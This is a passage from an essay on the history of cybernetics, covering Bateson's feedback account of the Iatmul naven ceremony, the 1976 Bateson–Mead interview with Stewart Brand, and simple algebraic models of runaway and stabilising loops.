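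A worse difficulty is that, on Bateson's own theory, naven may increase the boasting it is supposed to correct. An uncle performing naven is an admiring audience, like the women who watched Iatmul men show off, so his submission might feed the runaway. Bateson wondered whether the uncle was really caricaturing submission, which might well embarrass a nephew into silence. A description of the ceremony cannot settle this, because someone would have to watch whether nephews boasted less in the weeks that followed.

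### Does the effect explain the custom?

Even if naven does calm a village, this may not be why the Iatmul perform it. An effect can explain a custom only if it somehow helps to keep the custom going. Bateson recognized this danger in the glossary of *Naven*, where he writes that "no cell or organ cares two hoots about our survival" and warns that anyone who says a part behaves as it does in order to benefit the whole is close to a "teleological fallacy".

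The epilogue describes a loop in which rivalry brings on naven and naven reduces rivalry. It does not describe a second loop, in which the resulting calm keeps naven in use. A thermostat does not need the second loop because a householder had a reason to buy it, but nobody deliberately introduced naven.

Bateson had reported that Iatmul villages do split and that the new villages keep the old customs. Since a split does the custom no harm, he could not explain naven by saying that villages with it survive and villages without it break up. His theory of learning offered a better reply. In the epilogue he argues that people who keep taking part in switches between rivalry and submission learn to expect them and to make them in their own dealings. Each ceremony would then help to form the people who hold the next one. This feedback path could explain why naven persists, but it would work just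 as well if naven calmed nobody, so the stabilising effect still does not explain the custom.

### Quantity or pattern?

Wiener doubted that anyone could do useful mathematics on such questions. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he wrote that Bateson and Mead had urged him to turn to social problems, and explained why he would not make them his priority. He argued that good statistics require long runs under constant conditions, and social conditions change too quickly. For example, a single series of steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, would be of little use. Observers also disturb what they study, and Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had investigated would ever be quite the same again.

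Bateson and Mead replied that the mathematicians were asking for quantity when the matter was pattern. There is a good deal in this. Whether a circle of causes contains a reversing link depends on how its parts are connected, and an observer can sometimes discover that without measuring anything. Whether the link is strong enough is another matter, as a little algebra shows. Let r be the level of rivalry in a village, a the rate at which rivalry grows if left alone, n the number of naven held each year, and b the amount of rivalry that each one removes:

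dr/dt = ar − bn

If n is fixed, like an annual cricket match, rivalry runs away as soon as it rises above bn/a. If rivalry itself brings on more naven, so that n = cr, the equation becomes

dr/dt = (a − bc)r

With a = 0.1 per year, rivalry halves about every 14 years if bc = 0.15 and doubles about every 14 years if bc = 0.05. Both villages have the same pattern of causes. The reply therefore justifies looking for loops without numbers, but not concluding that a loop keeps a society stable.

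### How "feedback" came to mean comment

Meanwhile, the word "feedback" was coming to mean telling people how they did, which is usually what people want when they ask for it today. Mead blamed this on Kurt Lewin, a German-born social psychologist who belonged to the core group until his death in February 1947. In the 1976 interview, she said Lewin had taken feedback to mean that after doing something with a group "you went back and told them later what had happened".

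Lewin's own work does not support this. In *Frontiers in Group Dynamics*, Lewin (1947) listed "social feedback processes and social management" among the topics he would survey. In the second part, he argued that an organisation must connect the people who find out what an action has achieved with the people who carry it out, so that a gap between the intended and actual direction leads to a change in the action or the plan. This is control by the margin of error, very much as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had described it.

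Mead's complaint better fits the training movement that grew out of Lewin's work. In the summer of 1946 his team ran a workshop in Connecticut, where researchers met in the evenings to go over their observations of the day's discussions. Some participants asked to sit in and hear what the researchers had noticed about them, and the practice caught on. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kurt Lewin*, Lewin also helped found the National Training Laboratories, which made such sessions a standard method. By 1948 the *Journal of Social Issues* had published an article by David Jenkins called "Feedback and Group Self-Evaluation".

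In popular use, feedback means only the information people receive about their behavior, while Wiener's term also covers the effect of that information on what they do next. If a chairman hears that he interrupts people and then interrupts less, the loop is complete. If he carries on interrupting, he has received feedback only in the popular sense.

### Later uses and historians' verdicts

Bateson applied the method to psychiatry. In 1956, he and three colleagues published the double bind theory, in which they attributed schizophrenia to relationships where a person receives contradictory messages and can neither point out the contradiction nor leave. Psychiatrists no longer accept this as the cause of the illness. In "The Cybernetics of 'Self'" (1971), Bateson described alcoholism as a symmetrical contest between the drinker and the bottle, which Alcoholics Anonymous ends by getting the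 drinker to admit defeat.

Few anthropologists took up Bateson's later ideas. *The Ecology of the Anthropological Mind* (Guddemi, 2009) discusses three who did. One of them, Roy Rappaport, came closest to supplying what the naven study lacked. His *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968) treated the ritual cycle of the Maring, a people of the New Guinea Highlands, as a regulator of their pig herds, whose size is much easier to measure than rivalry.

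Historians have also been cautious. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims writes that much of the social science he read for the book did not convince him as science, and that some of it had "only a thin scientific veneer". Heims, a physicist, is judging the group's social scientists in general and does not single out Bateson or Mead. He made more progress with the book once he stopped assessing individual contributions and began to study how elite groups decide what counts as valuable work.

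The historian Ronald Kline questions whether there was a single cybernetics to apply. In *How Disunity Matters to the History of Cybernetics in the Human Sciences* (2020), he compares Bateson with four other American social scientists, including Talcott Parsons and Herbert Simon, and argues that they chose different cybernetic models for different purposes. If he is right, the failure of one model in one field is weak evidence about the others. Bateson's trouble measuring rivalry among the Iatmul, for example, does not count against Simon's models of decision-making.

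At the conferences, the anthropologists may have been most useful for their counterexamples, such as the ones Mead put to Kubie. Bali was probably their best. It was evidence against both von Neumann's assumption that a player always wants more and Bateson's own expectation that people everywhere will provoke each other to a climax.

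## What did they say about it in 1976?

In March 1976 Stewart Brand recorded a conversation with Bateson and Mead at Bateson's home near Santa Cruz, California. The two had been divorced for about twenty-five years. Brand had edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a directory of books and tools for the American counterculture, and had used the proceeds to start a magazine. The magazine published the conversation as *For God's Sake, Margaret* on pages 32 to 44 of its summer 1976 issue.

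*CCI 1.1. Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive* recounts that *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* had persuaded Brand that cybernetics was "the most potent tool" for understanding whole systems. Mead complained on the tape that Brand had got them talking about the conferences on the pretext of starting the recorder, when she and Bateson had meant to discuss why abstract thinkers need real data to play with. The transcript leaves out some reminiscence about later meetings, and a few minutes are missing where someone changed the cassette. Brand's headnote in the 1986 reprint dates the start of the conferences to 1947, a year late, and gives Mead's age as seventy-six when she was seventy-four.

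### The whole circuit

Bateson told Brand that most of the parts of cybernetics already existed in the nineteenth century. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had compared natural selection to the governor of a steam engine, since both check a deviation before it gets far. James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics of governors in 1868. The physiologist Claude Bernard had described how the body keeps its internal conditions steady. Bateson said nobody had put these together and seen that they shared a form.

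Two of his dates are wrong. He dated Wallace's comparison to 1856, but Wallace wrote the essay in February 1858. He placed Bernard at about 1890, but Bernard died in 1878, and the notes to the interview date his lectures to 1878–79. Neither mistake weakens the argument. A more important problem is that Wallace's comparison covers only half of natural selection. It shows how a species might shed its unfit variants but not how it could turn into a new one.

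Bateson drew a diagram to show what he thought had gone wrong since the conferences. He began with a closed circuit, in which a sense organ reports an event and the report affects what happens next. An engineer, he said, cuts the circuit in two places and calls one end the input and the other the output. The engineer then draws a box around the part between the cuts and studies that, though the lines of the box are "just conceptual lines after all". Bateson said that Wiener's cybernetics studies the whole circuit. There may be boxes inside it, but the organism and its environment form a single loop, and "you are part of the bigger circuit".

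A thermostat shows why it matters where the boundary of a system is drawn. Treated as a box, it takes in a temperature and gives out "on" or "off", and an engineer can describe it completely on a workbench. But he can't learn there whether a particular room will stay warm, because that also depends on the boiler, the walls and how often somebody opens a window.

Engineers knew this perfectly well, however. Suppose a box multiplies whatever enters it by A, and a feedback path takes a fraction B of the output y and subtracts it from the incoming signal r. Then y = A(r − By), which rearranges to

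y = Ar / (1 + AB)

With A = 100 and B = 0.1, the whole circuit multiplies the signal by about 9.1. If the box deteriorates until A is only 50, the circuit still multiplies the signal by about 8.3, a loss of about 8 per cent. Harold Black designed telephone amplifiers on this principle in 1927, two decades before Wiener named cybernetics.

Bateson also overstated Wiener's distance from the input-output approach, which the 1943 essay on purpose itself uses. Wiener recognised that anthropologists disturb the communities they study, but he treated this as a reason to distrust the data, whereas Bateson wanted to make the disturbance part of the subject.

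When Brand suggested that the narrower cyberneticians had gone off into computer science, Bateson replied, "Computer science is input-output." That was a fair description of a payroll program that read a stack of cards and printed cheques, but it does not fit a computer controlling a chemical plant, where each output changes the next input. Brand was well placed to object, because his book *Two Cybernetic Frontiers* had included earlier conversations with Bateson alongside a report on computer enthusiasts playing Spacewar. In that game, two people steer ships on a screen and each reacts to what the other has just done, so the players and the machine form one circuit.

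The diagram also puts the observer inside the circuit, but someone can study a whole circuit without being part of it. An astronomer, for example, can study the feedback that keeps a star from collapsing from outside. An anthropologist who lives in a village for two years does take part, because the villagers react to being watched and the anthropologist reacts to them. Bateson's point about the observer is therefore strongest for the kind of work he and Mead did.

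The diagram now circulates with a caption that dates it to 1973 and describes it as a contrast between first-order and second-order cybernetics. Second-order cybernetics counts the observer as part of the system observed, and its supporters called the earlier kind first-order. An online bibliography's entry for Bateson and Mead (1976) repeats the caption, with a note that the year must be wrong. The labels are also misleading. Nobody in the interview uses them, and the usual history puts Wiener in the first order, whereas Bateson and Mead placed him inside the circuit with themselves. They were contrasting cybernetics with engineering, and they thought cybernetics had included the observer from the start.

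Readers of *CoEvolution Quarterly* (1976) could still have made the connection, because the piece just before the interview was "On Observing Natural Systems", a conversation with Francisco Varela. Varela, a Chilean biologist, became one of the main figures in second-order cybernetics.

### Why cybernetics did not catch on

Brand asked why these ideas had never become common knowledge. Mead blamed American taste, saying that "Americans like mechanical machines" and like causes to run in a straight line. She compared them to the people of Manus, an island north of New Guinea where she had done fieldwork, and called both "moral cause-and-effect societies", in which you do one thing and another follows. She also blamed the schools. English biologists of Bateson's generation had studied several sciences side by side and would take one example from embryology and the next from geology, she said,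 whereas American pupils studied chemistry for a year and then dropped it.

Explanations based on national character are hard to test, and this one does not easily fit the fact that cybernetics took shape largely in the United States, at meetings that an American foundation paid for. The point about schools is more specific and more plausible, because someone who has never studied two sciences together has had little practice in noticing that they share a pattern.

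Mead's second explanation was that systems theory had spread in America in place of cybernetics. General systems theory, founded mainly by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, looked for principles that hold for systems of every kind. Mead and Bateson agreed that its followers, like the engineers, drew a boundary around the system and left themselves outside it. But Mead soon stopped separating the two fields. She described telling the audience at an Air Force dinner to use cybernetic thinking "as it had developed into general systems theory". She complained there that the Air Force modelled the Soviet Union as a system and the Army modelled the United States as one, in different units, while both ignored China. With either theory, they would have seen that they had drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

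Mead's third explanation was the Cold War. She had hoped that Americans and Russians could use cybernetics as a common language. Then somebody in the United States decided that Soviet cybernetics was dangerous, an intelligence report followed, and the subject became political. She concluded that two systems so opposed would do better to agree on limited goals than on a shared theory.

Mead said the Russians were "crazy about this right away", but Soviet writers denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Soviet scientists made it respectable only from about 1955, after Stalin's death. She also guessed that the Soviet Union had a hundred times as many people who understood it, but when Brand asked whether they were producing new ideas, she said nobody knew. She and Bateson had not been very curious about the Soviet side at the time. Bateson remembered a Russian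 who showed the group fifteen slides of circuits, and both of them had dismissed him.

Suspicion could well have ended Mead's diplomatic plan, but it explains much less about the American public. Americans tended to give a science money and attention when they feared a Soviet lead in it, as they did with space research after Sputnik.

### Petrol tax and breathing

Mead thought the United States was unusually full of runaways. Her example was a petrol tax that the government could spend only on roads, which she called "a perfect endless runaway". More roads bring more cars, more cars burn more petrol, and the extra tax builds more roads.

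Whether it runs away depends on the sums. Let R be the miles of road, τ the tax that the traffic on each mile brings in per year, u the yearly upkeep of a mile and m the cost of building a new one. If all the tax goes on roads,

dR/dt = R(τ − u)/m

With τ = $6,000, u = $1,000 and m = $100,000, the network grows at 5 per cent a year and doubles in about fourteen years. It stops growing if upkeep rises to $6,000, or if new roads attract so little extra traffic that τ falls to $1,000. "Endless" is therefore too strong, but Mead was right that the loop depends on reserving the money for roads. If legislators can spend it on schools, more driving need not lead to more roads. Since 1956 the federal Highway Trust Fund had worked much as she described, although in 1973 Congress began to let cities use some of it for public transport.

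Bateson answered with a different worry, that Americans regulate by whatever they can get hold of and neglect what they really care about. Prosecutors, for instance, catch gangsters for evading income tax. This gets a result, but it works through a side issue and gives nobody any insight into organised crime. Brand pointed out that the body does the same when it uses carbon dioxide to control breathing. Bateson agreed that this was exactly the problem, and said his rule had once been "never to use the lethal variable to control the feedback". Lack of oxygen kills a suffocating person, but breathing responds to surplus carbon dioxide because, he said, by the time oxygen ran short it would be too late.

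The physiology is only partly right, because the body also monitors oxygen, the lethal variable, as a secondary signal. Carbon dioxide does dominate the control of breathing at rest, mainly by making the fluid around the brain more acidic. But sensors in the carotid bodies, two small organs in the neck, also respond to oxygen. They drive breathing hard once the pressure of oxygen in the arteries falls below about 60 millimetres of mercury, from a normal level near 95, which is why climbers breathe faster at high altitude. Corneille Heymans won a Nobel Prize for work on these sensors in 1938.

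Bateson's rule can fail when a swimmer takes many deep breaths before a dive. The breaths flush out carbon dioxide without storing much more oxygen, so under water he can run short of oxygen and faint before he feels any strong need to breathe. A harmless substitute gives early warning only while it tracks the lethal variable, so a regulator also needs some check on the lethal variable itself.

Mead applied the same rule to children. If you want a child to eat spinach, she said, it is safer to promise a trip to the circus than ice cream. Once food is the reward, a child who wants a fight can have one by eating badly, and the conflict then affects the child's eating, which the parent is trying to protect.

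### The society that would not study itself

Mead also told a story about an early meeting of the Society for General Systems Research in Atlanta, with about twenty people present. She had proposed that the new society apply systems theory to its own organisation. Nobody knew who she was, and she felt "like the little old lady in tennis shoes". Afterwards she spoke to Ashby, the psychiatrist who had shown the Macy group his homeostat, and he said, "You mean we should apply our principles to ourselves?" Bateson asked what tone of voice Ashby had used. Mead replied that it was light and playful, but that he was rejecting the idea.

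Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, dates the meeting to December 1955 and compares three of Mead's accounts of it. Her proposal stays much the same, but in a 1974 version the whole group laughs and asks whether she means they should think about themselves. The rebuff therefore probably happened, but Ashby's exact words are doubtful.

Mead said the idea went back to a wartime letter in which Bateson proposed planning an organisation in relation to its purposes. Sweeting found extracts from what is likely that letter among Mead's papers. Bateson sent it from Ceylon in December 1944, when he was planning a school for anthropologists. He worked out how many students, teachers and fieldworkers the school should have as it grew, and he wanted newcomers to arrive slowly enough to absorb its way of thinking.

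In 1967 Mead put the same challenge to the American Society for Cybernetics at its first conference. She asked how large it should be and how it could "keep from getting steadily older", and suggested that it might plan to die in ten years. The question about age has a simple answer. Suppose the members' average age is A, and each year a fraction f of them leave, at the average age, while the same number of newcomers join at age n. The average rises by one year through ageing and falls by f(A − n) through recruitment, so it settles at

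A = n + 1/f

If newcomers are 30 and replace 5 per cent of the members each year, the average age settles at 50. At 10 per cent it settles at 40, but half the membership turns over in less than seven years, which is what Bateson's letter warned against. A society that had taken Mead seriously could have chosen a rate between the two.

Mead gave her talk no title. Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy proceedings and was also editing the proceedings that included her talk, could not reach her because she was away on fieldwork, so he called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". It appeared under that name in 1968. He used the title again for a book his students produced in 1974 and for a short paper in 1979, in which he argued that social cybernetics must be second-order, with an observer who enters the system and may state his own purpose. He credited Mead as an inspiration. Sweeting thinks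 her proposal was broader and more practical than von Foerster's interest in how individuals observe and know. Her questions support this reading, since they were about recruitment and size, which a committee could have acted on.

Ranulph Glanville, president of the American Society for Cybernetics from 2009 to 2014, did act on the idea. He ran conferences as conversations, so that participants could change the programme as they went along. Sweeting found these conferences frustrating and exciting.

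### The camera on the tripod

The quarrel that gave the interview its title began when Bateson said he disliked cameras on tripods, "just grinding". His own team had used them in the later part of its research on schizophrenia, and he called the result disastrous. He said a photographic record should be an art form. Mead answered that a work of art "has been altered", and Bateson replied, "I don't think it exists unaltered."

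Mead wanted a record that other people could study later, with as nearly as possible the same access as the person who made it. Bateson objected to "a dead camera on top of a bloody tripod". He said he would want to be over there with the camera if Brand scratched his own back. Mead pointed out that he would then miss Brand kicking the cat under the table. Bateson said that a camera catches only one per cent of what happens, and he wanted that one per cent to tell. When Mead kept talking about people jumping around taking pictures, he said, "Nobody's talking about that, Margaret, for God's sake."

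They were partly arguing over Bateson's own work. In Bali he and Mead had taken some 25,000 photographs and 22,000 feet of film. Mead said other people had been finding new things in the films for twenty-five years. Marion Stranahan had noticed a limpness in the Balinese body, and Betty Thompson had spent six months on a single sequence. Bateson said the films were good because he had chosen where to stand. They also disagreed about how long the shots were. Mead remembered three minutes, the longest the camera would run on one winding, while Bateson said that few ran that long and that he considered twenty seconds a long sequence. She thought he would have used a 1,200-foot reel, about half an hour of 16 mm film, if he had had one, and he agreed but said he would have been wrong to do so.

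Bateson was right that every record is selected, because somebody has to decide where the tripod stands and when the film runs, but some selections distort the record more than others. Suppose a Balinese mother turns away in 30 out of 100 flirtations with her child. A camera that runs throughout will show her turning away in 30 per cent of them. A photographer who starts filming when he senses a snub coming might catch 27 of the 30 and only 7 of the other 70. She would turn away in 27 of his 34 sequences, or 79 per cent. His film may be better than the fixed camera's for seeing how a snub works, but nobody could use it to find out how common snubs are.

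This brings the argument back to the yellow paper. When Bateson held the camera, he was part of a circuit, because what he saw changed where he moved and therefore what he filmed next. A tripod breaks that loop but leaves others intact, since people may still behave differently because a camera is there. When Bateson said that he was inside the box, Mead said that she was too. She wanted more people to be able to study the film, including herself later in life, when she could return to it with a better theory.

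The media artist Jamie Allen (2026), in *for gods sake*, reads the quarrel differently, as an argument over first-order and second-order cybernetics, with Mead's tripod outside the system and Bateson's moving camera inside it. This contrast holds only if we ignore Mead's own statement about the box. It also turns a disagreement about method into one about whether an observer can stand outside the system at all, on which Mead and Bateson agreed. Allen is more persuasive on Brand's part. The magazine's cover promised readers "Margaret Mead fighting with Gregory Bateson", so the magazine was promoting the quarrel as well as reporting it.

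Allen's larger charge is that the wish to diagram human relationships became the digital platforms' business of storing and predicting them. Brand is a real link, since he later helped found the WELL, an early online community, and mentored Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*. But personal ties do not show that the platforms got the practice from anthropology, and firms had other reasons, including advertising, to collect such data. Bateson's remarks in the interview also fit the story badly. A company that tunes its service by counting clicks regulates by the value it can catch hold of, which is what he had complained about in the case of the gangsters.
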